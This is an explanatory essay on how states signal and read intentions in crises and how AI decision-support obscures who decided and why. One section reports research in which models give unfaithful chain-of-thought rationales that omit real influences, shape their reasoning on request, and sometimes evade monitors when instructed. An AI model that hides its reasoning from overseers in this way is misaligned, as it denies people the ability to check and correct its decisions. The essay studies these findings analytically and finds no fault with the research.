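# AI-shaped decisions and the reading of signals in international crises

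## How states signal and read intentions in a crisis

An international crisis is a confrontation between governments in which at least one thinks war is likely enough to prepare for. Each side tries to learn what the other wants and how far it will go, and has to rely on speeches, diplomatic notes, troop movements and aircraft flights. In political science, a signal is a statement or action that a government uses to tell another state about its intentions or resolve. Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risks, including war, over an issue. An outside observer is a rival, ally or third state that sees a government's statements and actions but not the deliberations behind them.

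Artificial intelligence (AI) can now help to produce the conduct that observers read, and can help observers to read it. Most signalling theory predates this and assumes that people chose the acts, or at least that people made the blunders.

### Why a rival's word is not enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with a dispute over $100 in which war costs each side $20. If each side has an even chance of winning the whole sum, war is worth $30 to each ($50 minus $20). Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that state A wins a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting. Any division that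 gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is then better for both than war. This interval is the bargaining range, and the puzzle is why states sometimes fight even when it exists.

Part of Fearon's answer is that leaders have private information about their own forces, plans and willingness to fight. Suppose state A is deciding how much disputed territory to seize and does not know how bad a war would be for state B. Taking more territory leaves A better off if B gives way, but it also makes B more likely to fight. Fearon proves that under broad conditions A's best choice carries some risk of war.

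Ignorance alone does not explain much, though, because A could ask B whether it is ready to fight. But B has a reason to lie. If A took less whenever B claimed to be ready, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. Fearon finds that when B loses nothing by making the claim, the risk of war is the same as if B had never spoken. He allows one exception, for states that deal with each other often enough, over similar enough matters, to have a reputation for honesty worth protecting.

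The July crisis of 1914 followed much the same pattern. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to talk like that in any case. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, in Fearon's reading, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become harder for both Austria and Germany.

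States also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to more than 100 percent, which shrinks or removes the bargaining range. Japan had much better intelligence, and it would have gained by persuading the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have given away its plan.

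### What makes a signal informative

Talk alone fails to show resolve because a bluffing state loses nothing by saying the same things. Fearon argues that an informative signal must be costly in a way that might deter a less resolved state from sending it. The usual methods he lists include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false.

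Suppose an irresolute state would gain 3 by persuading its rival that it is resolute, and a resolute state would gain 8. If a signal costs 2, it is worth sending for both, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it. If it costs 9, neither would send it. If it costs 5, the resolute state comes out 3 ahead and the irresolute state would lose 2, so only the resolute state sends the signal and the rival can believe it. The signal separates the two types when it costs more than the irresolute state would gain by sending it but less than the resolute state would gain, which in this example means any cost between 3 and 8. Knowing that a gesture was costly is not enough to establish that it meets this condition.

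Real cases are less clear-cut, since leaders misjudge their gains and observers misjudge the costs. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it faces a resolute state. If 90 per cent of resolute states and 30 per cent of irresolute ones would send a given signal, the rival should raise its estimate to two thirds (0.36 divided by 0.54) after seeing it. If both types were equally likely to send the signal, the estimate should stay at 40 per cent, however dramatic the signal looked.

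*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two classic ways to make a signal credible, sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it signals by spending something it cannot get back, whatever happens next. Leaders tie their hands by ensuring that backing out later would hurt them, typically by making a public threat that voters or colleagues would punish them for abandoning. Fearon calls that punishment an audience cost.

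Tying hands works because the audience cost falls on leaders who bluff. Suppose a leader would suffer an audience cost of 10 if he dropped a public threat, and he thinks there is an even chance that the rival will challenge it. If he means to back down when challenged, his expected loss is 5, which is more than the irresolute state's gain of 3, so he does better not to make the threat. If he means to fight, he expects no audience cost. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states the general rule that a signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one.

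In Fearon's game model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties his hands loses little if the rival yields, but will find it hard to back down if the rival does not. Fearon also found that leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged that this was puzzling, since the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to operate in every real case.

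One reason may be that actual signals combine different effects. Mobilising an army costs money whatever the outcome, but it also makes victory likelier if war comes, which makes the state more willing to fight. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) built both effects into one model and found that bluffing then becomes possible. People also may not respond to costs as smoothly as the theory implies. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms, found in experiments that a small sunk cost or lightly tied hands made a signal no more credible than a free one. Credibility jumped only when the cost was high. A government that sends a modestly costly signal may therefore gain no credibility from it.

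### Chance and assurance

Between nuclear powers, the most destructive threat is also the hardest to believe, because a leader who started a nuclear war over a city or an island would destroy his own country along with the enemy's. The American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round this in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). A state can take a step after which catastrophe might happen without anyone choosing it, and leave the rival to decide whether to let the danger continue.

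A state can send a costly signal by accepting a risk of war. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for each side, and a state takes a step that carries a 5 per cent chance of one. Its expected loss is 5. A state that values the disputed issue at 8 might accept that, but one that values it at 3 would not, so willingness to run the risk is evidence of resolve. The danger has to be real, because if leaders could remove it at will, the step would be no better evidence of resolve than talk that risks nothing.

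In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) lists mechanical failure, human error, false alarms and unauthorised launches among the ways chance can affect a nuclear crisis, and automated retaliation may be another. But he also suggests that when the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control, the standoff is less a contest of nerve, and one of them may find it less humiliating to step back. Johnson concedes that his arguments, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation to test them on.

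A coercive threat works by offering the rival a choice, so every threat needs an assurance attached, and the rival has to find both credible. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that he will be safe if he stops, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

How hard it is to give this assurance depends on the threat's purpose. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep a rival from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make the rival do something. A state that makes a deterrent threat can wait. The assurance is built into the threat and becomes more convincing each day that the rival stays put and nothing happens. To compel a rival, a state normally has to start doing something that hurts the rival, set a deadline, and stop when the rival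 complies. The rival must then judge how far it has to retreat and whether another demand will follow. Schelling thought that governments used to deterrence tended to dwell on what they would do to a disobedient rival and neglect to say what would satisfy them.

If Yoder is right, assurance is also harder to make believable than resolve. A state that wants to look tough can often find a signal that would hurt only a weak state, but one that wants to look peaceful usually has to do something that would hurt even an honest sender, such as pulling back troops it might need if the other side turned out to be hostile. Honest states therefore hesitate, which makes them hard to tell from dishonest ones. A rising power is even harder to believe, because its good behaviour may only reflect its present weakness. Yoder does not claim that reassurance is impossible.

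Failed assurance is most dangerous when striking first gives an advantage. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressed to strike first. In Fearon's notation, *p*<sub>f</sub> is A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *p*<sub>s</sub> is its chance if B does. When *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> exceeds the combined cost of war, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, no peaceful division can hold by itself, because at least one side would do better by attacking. If going first raises A's chance from 0.4 to 0.7 and a war would cost each side 0.1, the advantage of 0.3 outweighs the combined cost of 0.2. Both sides might still prefer a settlement to war, but neither could trust the other to keep it. Schelling observes that a rival that expects an attack anyway has even more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner.

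### How observers misread

The discussion so far assumes that the observer correctly weighs each act by how likely each type of rival would be to take it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, spent much of his career studying how real officials fall short of this. Several of the conjectures in his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* concern the gap between what the sender and the receiver of a signal have in mind. Misunderstanding is likely, he suggests, when the two are preoccupied with different things. It gets worse the longer the sender works on a plan, because the plan comes to seem obvious to him and he assumes it is equally obvious to everyone else.

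Observers fit ambiguous evidence to categories they already hold. Jervis distinguishes an observer who has no concept for what he is seeing from one who has the concept but thinks it does not apply. British and French statesmen of the 1930s knew that a state could have unlimited ambitions but did not think Hitler's Germany did. The second kind of error should be easier to correct than a missing concept, other things being equal. But contrary evidence that arrives a piece at a time tends not to change an observer's view, because each piece is small enough to explain away.

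Experience supplies many of the categories people use to interpret signals, but it does not always help. After the war of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought Bismarck was preparing for another war because his manoeuvres resembled his earlier ones, although his main aim was now to preserve what he had. Jervis also cites an experiment in which advanced students of police work saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Training had made them readier to see violence, but not necessarily more accurate. Jervis suspects that professional diplomats are similarly ready to see aggression, so that they seldom miss an aggressor but more often mistake a peaceful state for one.

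Two of the hypotheses apply directly to acts that nobody planned. Jervis proposes that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and to see their behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. An official knows from daily experience how often one part of his own government does not know what another is doing. He sees only what the rival's ship or aircraft does, so he looks for a purpose behind it. Johnson lists the same habit among the reasons leaders underestimate the risk of accidents in a crisis.

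### The U-2 of 27 October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is an example from long before AI. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy sent the navy to stop further deliveries. Both countries put forces on alert. On 27 October, with the dispute unresolved, the American pilot Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2, an unarmed high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, from Alaska to the North Pole and back. His mission, which was unrelated to Cuba, was to collect air samples that might contain debris from Soviet nuclear tests.

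Maultsby was steering by the stars because a magnetic compass is of little use near the pole, but the northern lights hid them. He turned the wrong way and crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula, at the far eastern end of Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him but could not reach his altitude. American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home, carrying nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided a long way, and landed safely on the Alaskan coast.

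No American leader had intended any of it. To the Soviets, the flight could have been a navigational mistake, a provocation or a last look at targets before a nuclear attack, and the alert made the worst of these easier to believe than it would have been a month earlier. In his letter to Kennedy of 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked how he was supposed to regard such a flight at such a time, and warned that Soviet forces could easily have taken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber and been pushed into a fateful step. Kennedy replied the same day that the aircraft had been sampling air and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error. He expressed regret and said he would take precautions to prevent it from happening again.

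Kennedy was telling the truth, but by Fearon's test his explanation gave Moscow little reason to believe him, because a government that had sent the aircraft on purpose would also have had every reason to call it a mistake. The flight itself was better evidence, since a single aircraft had strayed into Soviet airspace and left again, with no bombers behind it. It is hard to say how much the episode mattered in Moscow, because Khrushchev complained about it in the same letter in which he agreed to remove the missiles.

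Washington faced a similar puzzle that day when a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval, but some of Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet leadership had deliberately escalated, as Jervis's hypothesis about centralisation would predict.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and these episodes help distinguish two kinds that leaders do not plan. Accidental escalation begins with an act that no responsible leader intended. It would have occurred if Soviet commanders had answered Maultsby's flight with force and the Americans had responded. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that the other side takes more seriously than the actor expected. For example, a government might disperse its bombers to protect them, and its rival might read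 the move as preparation for a strike. An observer cannot always tell a mistaken act from a deliberate one, and may respond to both in the same way.

### Where software enters the decision

In 1962, only a person could have been behind an unexplained act, whether a lost pilot, a local commander or a president. Software adds other possible sources, and these differ enough to need separate names.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For example, a warning system might sound an alarm whenever a radar track exceeds a set speed on a set heading. Engineers can usually trace an output to the rule that produced it, although a rule can still misfire in circumstances the people who wrote it did not foresee.

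Machine learning replaces most handwritten rules with examples. Engineers give a program many cases, such as satellite photographs with and without missile launchers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. The finished system may do well on new photographs, but its engineers may struggle to explain why it gave a particular answer.

A language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It can summarise intelligence reports, draft a diplomatic message or set out options in a crisis. It may give different answers to the same question. Developers can also connect it to other software so that its output triggers actions.

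A decision-support system is software that analyses, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides. The term refers to the software's role, so the system may use fixed rules, machine learning, a language model or a combination of these.

Software that recommends intercepting an aircraft gives advice, and nothing happens until an officer issues the order. Delegation means giving a machine authority to act without a further human decision. People still choose whether to switch the system on and what limits to set, but they do so earlier, without knowing the particular circumstances in which it will act. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve each action before it happens.

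The line between machine advice and human decision can be clearer formally than in practice. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Johnson suggests that people may defer because they presume that the output rests on hard science or that the machine works at a speed and complexity beyond them, or because they fear being outsmarted by it. An officer who has a minute to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it keeps the authority to refuse but may seldom use it.

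## What outside observers cannot see when AI shapes a decision

Suppose two states both claim the waters of a narrow strait. One morning, satellite photographs show that three destroyers from one state have left port and turned towards the strait. The other state's analysts have until evening to tell their government what the move means. A language model in the defence ministry that sent the ships had compared five possible responses to a recent incident and ranked the deployment first, and the defence minister ordered it. The analysts can see the ships and their course and can read whatever the ministry publishes, but they don't know about the model's ranking or the minister's order.

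### Whether AI was used

Governments kept military advice secret long before AI, so the analysts cannot take silence about AI as a sign that people did all the work. They may know that the ministry has bought AI software, but they can infer little from that about Monday's order, because the ministry might use the software to plan fuel deliveries but not strategy.

People much closer to such decisions face the same difficulty. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews *The Double Black Box* (2025) by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. According to the review, Deeks warns that members of Congress will not necessarily know whether intelligence officials used AI to produce a key report. Members may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. A rival's analysts are unlikely to know more unless they have a spy in the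 government.

A yes-or-no question about AI may also be too simple. Patel points out that the rules for notifying Congress are written for separate, identifiable actions, while AI systems that support military command may run continuously. Software could have filtered the radar reports, summarised the intelligence and drafted the list of options before anyone asked for a recommendation. The ministry could then truthfully deny that AI had recommended the deployment, even though AI had shaped everything the minister read.

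### Who decided

Even if a leak tells the analysts that a model was involved, they still do not know what the people did, and the satellite photographs would not show it. The minister may have argued over the ranking with her staff before choosing the deployment. An officer may have approved it in a minute, along with forty other items. Or the navy may have given software standing permission to move ships within set limits, while a duty officer watched and could cancel the order.

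A promise to keep a human in the loop would, if true, rule out the standing permission, but the analysts still would not know whether the minister deliberated or an officer clicked a button. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of research on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) ask whether a leader at the top of such a loop would understand it or be able to control it. They also doubt that there would be only one loop. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations that often treat one another as rivals, and Erskine and Miller expect different organisations, and even groups within them, to run their own AI systems. A president might receive conflicting machine assessments, or one recommendation blended from several, so even an insider might struggle to say whether "the AI" had favoured an action.

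Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that as AI systems become more complex, people start to merge the operators, designers and regulators responsible for a decision into a single vague agent they call "AI". Analysts normally try to work out who in the other government wanted a move and what that person hopes to gain, and this merging makes that harder.

### What the government itself cannot explain

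After the U-2 strayed over Chukotka in 1962, the American government could ask the pilot what had gone wrong. If the rival telephones to ask about the destroyers, an honest ministry can say which options the model compared and who approved the result. But the ministry may not be able to say why the model ranked the deployment above a diplomatic protest, because even a trained model's owner has difficulty establishing why it gave a particular output, a problem known as model opacity. The minister can explain why she accepted the ranking, but if she accepted it because she trusted the model, the rival has learned very little.

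Erskine and Miller treat this mainly as a problem of legitimacy. Citizens and other governments expect a state to justify going to war, and a state that relied on opaque advice may be unable to explain its decision adequately or even fully understand it. In a crisis, the problem would arise sooner. The ministry could admit that it does not know why the model recommended the deployment, which would sound evasive, or offer a plausible reason that might be wrong. The rival would have little reason to believe either answer, as with Kennedy's explanation of the U-2 flight.

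Deeks mainly argues that secrecy and model opacity make each other worse. *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that Deeks wrote before the book appeared, describes national security decisions as already a black box because of classification and weak oversight. Putting an opaque model inside that box creates a double black box. Outsiders cannot properly check the decisions, and the officials who make them cannot fully understand how the model contributed.

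When a government keeps a human decision secret, someone inside usually knows the reasons, and a leak or official inquiry may eventually reveal them. When a company publishes an opaque model, outsiders can still test it and measure how often it goes wrong. When a government uses an opaque model in secret, outsiders cannot test it and insiders have no complete explanation to leak.

Deeks describes how AI hinders the institutions that are supposed to supervise the executive. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a private contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed or how much autonomy it had. When a decision turns out to be illegal or foolish, it will be harder to determine who was at fault.

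Deeks writes about democratic accountability in the United States, not about how foreign governments read one another. But her argument applies more strongly to those governments, because a rival has no right to demand documents or question officials. She expects allies, by contrast, to know something about the tools the American military is developing or using, and to have some leverage when Washington needs their help. An ally and a rival could therefore watch the same three destroyers and have very different ideas of what lay behind the order.

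### Whether the model's own account is reliable

Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about one of Deeks's lectures, objects that it is possible to build AI systems that can be asked why they made a decision. Many language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. If the ministry's model had written that the rival's recent exercise looked like cover for a landing, the ministry would have an explanation to examine and perhaps to share.

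A model's explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert chose B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. The rate at which these models disclosed their reliance on hints was often below 20 per cent.

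*Lie to Me* (2026) also describes earlier experiments in which researchers altered the reasoning itself by cutting a chain of thought short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning to reach it. The paper also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that study tried only one type of hint. Even a chain of thought that appears faithful can leave out a key factor.

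These experiments don't give an error rate for naval planning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that the role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty, so a figure from quiz questions may not carry over to a problem the model has to work through step by step. The experiments still give the ministry a reason not to assume that the model's account of its reasoning is accurate.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can work out what a model did, and why, from the evidence it leaves.

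OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured this under ordinary conditions. Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor could see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score depended on catching the behaviour in question without raising false alarms.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing, and the gap narrowed when its reasoning was longer. But it persisted in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In those tests, a deliberate change to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". An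 official who read that rationale would have seen a coherent explanation that omitted a real influence on the answer.

OpenAI also tested how well the models could follow instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, 1.7 per cent. OpenAI considers this an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to obscure it. For the analysts, it also raises the possibility that a government that controls a model could have it write reasoning intended for foreign readers.

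When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its concerns rest largely on tests of this kind and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It also found no evidence that the model could hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Tasks that need a lot of reasoning should therefore be harder for the model to hide.

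Monitors that could read the model's reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. The analysts watching the destroyers see even less than OpenAI's action-only monitor did, since they can see the ships but not the model's recommendation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, look beyond the written reasoning. They translate a model's internal computation into words as it generates each piece of reasoning, and train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. A ministry might be able to use such a method on its own model, but a rival could not use it without access to the model's internals.

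### Updates and unfamiliar situations

Suppose the same ministry has sent destroyers towards the strait ten times before, always on the same model's advice, and the ships stopped short nine times. From that record, the analysts might put the chance that the ships will stop again at 90 per cent. Then they learn that the ministry has replaced the model. If there is an even chance that the new model behaves like the old one, and they would otherwise put the chance of the ships stopping at 50 per cent, their estimate should fall to 70 per cent (half of 90 plus half of 50). If they don't learn of the replacement, they will keep using 90 per cent.

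Human governments change too, but newspapers usually report the appointment of a new defence minister. They may not report a software update, and updates can come quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. On 1 May, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude model, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

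Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not kept pace. Foreign observers have a related problem, because the software used in one deployment may have been replaced by the next. If the military has had little time to learn how a new model behaves, a rival's analysts will have had even less.

An AI system's behaviour can change even when nobody has updated it. *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that developers often build AI applications in simulated environments and train them on past scenarios, which may be incomplete or unlike future ones. Serious crises are rare, so observers will know a system mostly from calmer times, and in simulations even a deadline can change what a model does. If the destroyers sail past their usual stopping point, the analysts may conclude that the minister has become more aggressive when the cause is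 a new model or an old one facing unfamiliar conditions.

### Are human leaders any easier to read?

The minister's own reasons are hard to see too. She might send the destroyers because she is angry or because an election is near, and she may not know which reason mattered more. *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* concedes that judging an adversary's resolve "was never foolproof", since people are unpredictable and sometimes undermine their own goals. AI might also improve the decision. Erskine and Miller describe a contribution in which Vold suggests that decision-support systems could help commanders compare courses of action and reduce the effects of fatigue.

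A model is also easier to study in one respect than a minister, who cannot decide again as if she had never read a particular report. If the ministry has saved the version of the model it used, along with the instructions and data, it can remove the report about the rival's exercise, run the model again, and see whether it still ranks the deployment first. It can repeat the test many times to allow for variation in the answers. The results would be evidence of what influenced the ranking, even if the model's inner workings remained obscure and its written reasoning did not reflect how it produced the answer.

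Human decisions also leave records, but AI may displace some of them. In another article that Erskine and Miller introduce, Logan observes that bureaucracies in Western democracies produce documents, such as minutes of meetings, when they deliberate about war, and that these can later help hold decision-makers to account. Logan fears that AI will replace some of this documented deliberation with uncertainty. A ministry might therefore have a perfect log of a model's outputs but very little record of why anyone agreed with them. She looks to the rules of evidence in international criminal law for ways to apportion responsibility when internal records are missing and certainty is impossible, an approach that does not depend on making the model transparent.

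Good records are mainly useful to their owner. With them, the ministry might discover that the ranking rested on a mistaken intelligence report and recall the ships. The rival gains nothing from a log it cannot see, and if the ministry disclosed one, the rival would have to consider whether it was genuine and complete. The analysts have some independent evidence about the minister. They can read her speeches, study her conduct in earlier disputes and talk to diplomats who have met her. They might be able to buy a commercial version of the model and experiment with it, but they would not know how the ministry had modified its own version or what instructions and secret data that version had received.

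The comparison with human leaders therefore answers Deeks's worry about accountability better than it answers the analysts' problem. An inspector with enough access and time might learn more about a machine's recommendation than about a minister's motives, but the analysts have no access and have to report by evening.

### The public evidence on current use

Erskine and Miller accept that their proposition about AI informing decisions to go to war "remains speculative", but they call AI's more direct use imminent and inevitable. They note that AI already contributes indirectly by helping to collect and analyze intelligence. Companies, including contractors working with American special forces, have reportedly tested systems meant to predict military aggression.

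Much of the clearest recent evidence comes from the United States and concerns targeting in a war that had already begun. American forces started striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. But Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for such decisions without explicitly limiting where in the process they can use AI.

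There is less evidence about the use of AI at higher levels. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes a 2025 statement by the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The commander said that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence, but it is unclear what the AI did there. Siegel, in *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions*, reports that every commander's update at US Army Pacific starts with a discussion of possible uses of AI.

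None of this establishes whether a model has recommended a threat, a major deployment or a war to a head of government, and American practice is a poor guide to what other governments do. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August, add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects and had made no statement about their status.

Such questions can stay open long after an attack. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile strike hit a school in the town of Minab, and a United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths. Within days, Futurism asked the Pentagon about the use of AI in the attack and got no answer (*Pentagon Refuses to Say If AI Was Used to Select Elementary School*). On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified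 it. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) appeared on 24 March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that his company did not know exactly how the military had used its models.

Some details emerged later from officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report, lists faulty intelligence, old images and heavy reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

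Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site of the Minab strike as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision.

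## Inferring intent when a machine may have caused the action

A week after the destroyers reach the strait, an uncrewed patrol boat from the same navy rams a coastguard vessel from the other state. The analysts do not know whether software or an officer on shore was steering the boat. Their government asks how likely the rival is to be hostile, meaning that it intends to take the strait by force. The collision may have been the opening move of an attack, or the boat's software may have misjudged a turn.

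### What the collision tells the analysts

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The analysts need a prior, which is their estimate of hostility before the collision. They also need to estimate how likely such a collision would be if the rival were hostile and how likely if it were not. Let H stand for a hostile rival, N for one that is not hostile, and A for the act. Reading the vertical bar as "given", the rule is:

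P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | N) × P(N)]

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the prior probability that the rival is hostile is 0.20. A hostile rival would order the provocation with probability 0.80, and a non-hostile one with probability 0.05, perhaps because an admiral wants to show his navy's resolve. If only people can cause the act, the numerator of the formula is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16, and the denominator is 0.16 + (0.05 × 0.80), or 0.20. The estimated probability of hostility therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

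Suppose there is also a 0.20 chance that the boat's software causes a collision when nobody would have ordered one. The probability of a collision is then 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84 for a hostile rival and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24 for a rival that is not hostile. The top of the formula becomes 0.168 and the bottom 0.36, so the estimated probability that the rival is hostile is 0.47.

The collision still more than doubles the estimate, but it is much weaker evidence than before. Without the machine, a collision was 16 times as likely from a hostile rival as from any other. With the machine, it is only 3.5 times as likely. Over 1,000 crises with these probabilities, there would be 360 collisions:

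| Cause of the collision | Rival is hostile | Rival is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody ordered it | 160 | 40 |
| The machine malfunctioned | 8 | 152 |
| Total | 168 | 192 |

Human accidents weaken the evidence in the same way, as the stray U-2 did in 1962. Software can change how common accidents are and leave outsiders with little basis for estimating their frequency. The analysts' estimate of hostility after the collision is 0.68 if they put the chance of a malfunction at 0.05, but 0.30 if they put it at 0.50.

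They also have to allow for not knowing whether software was in control. Suppose they think an officer and software were equally likely to have been steering, and that the chance of a malfunction was zero with an officer and 0.40 with software. The average chance of a malfunction is then 0.20, so their estimate is again 0.47. It would rise to 0.80 if they learned that an officer had been steering, and fall to 0.34 if they learned that software had been.

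A second collision would raise the estimate from 0.47 to 0.75 if the malfunctions were independent. But boats running the same software may share a fault, in which case several collisions in one day could be little more informative than one. Restraint keeps its full value as evidence in this model. If no collision happens, the estimate falls to 0.05 whether or not the machine can malfunction, because a malfunction can only add collisions.

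### Punishing an accident and excusing an attack

If the government considers striking a rival that is not hostile exactly as bad as failing to respond to a hostile one, it should strike back only when the estimated probability that the rival is hostile is above 0.50. It would strike at 0.80 and hold back at 0.47.

If the government held back after all 360 collisions, it would leave unanswered 160 attacks that a hostile rival had ordered. Striking back every time would punish 192 rivals that were not hostile, including 152 that had not meant to cause a collision. The government can make one of these errors rarer by accepting more of the other, but it needs better evidence to reduce both. If it thought an unanswered attack was twice as bad as a mistaken strike, its threshold for striking would fall to a one-third probability that the rival was hostile. It would then strike at a probability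 of 0.47, and more than half its targets would be rivals that were not hostile.

The government can also misjudge the chance of a malfunction. Jervis hypothesised that officials see too much central direction in a rival's behaviour, which would lead them to put that chance too low. An analyst who ignored malfunctions would report 0.80 when the right figure was 0.47. But an analyst who had read a lot about faulty AI might make the opposite mistake and report 0.47 for a boat that an officer had steered.

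### Why an attacker would blame the machine

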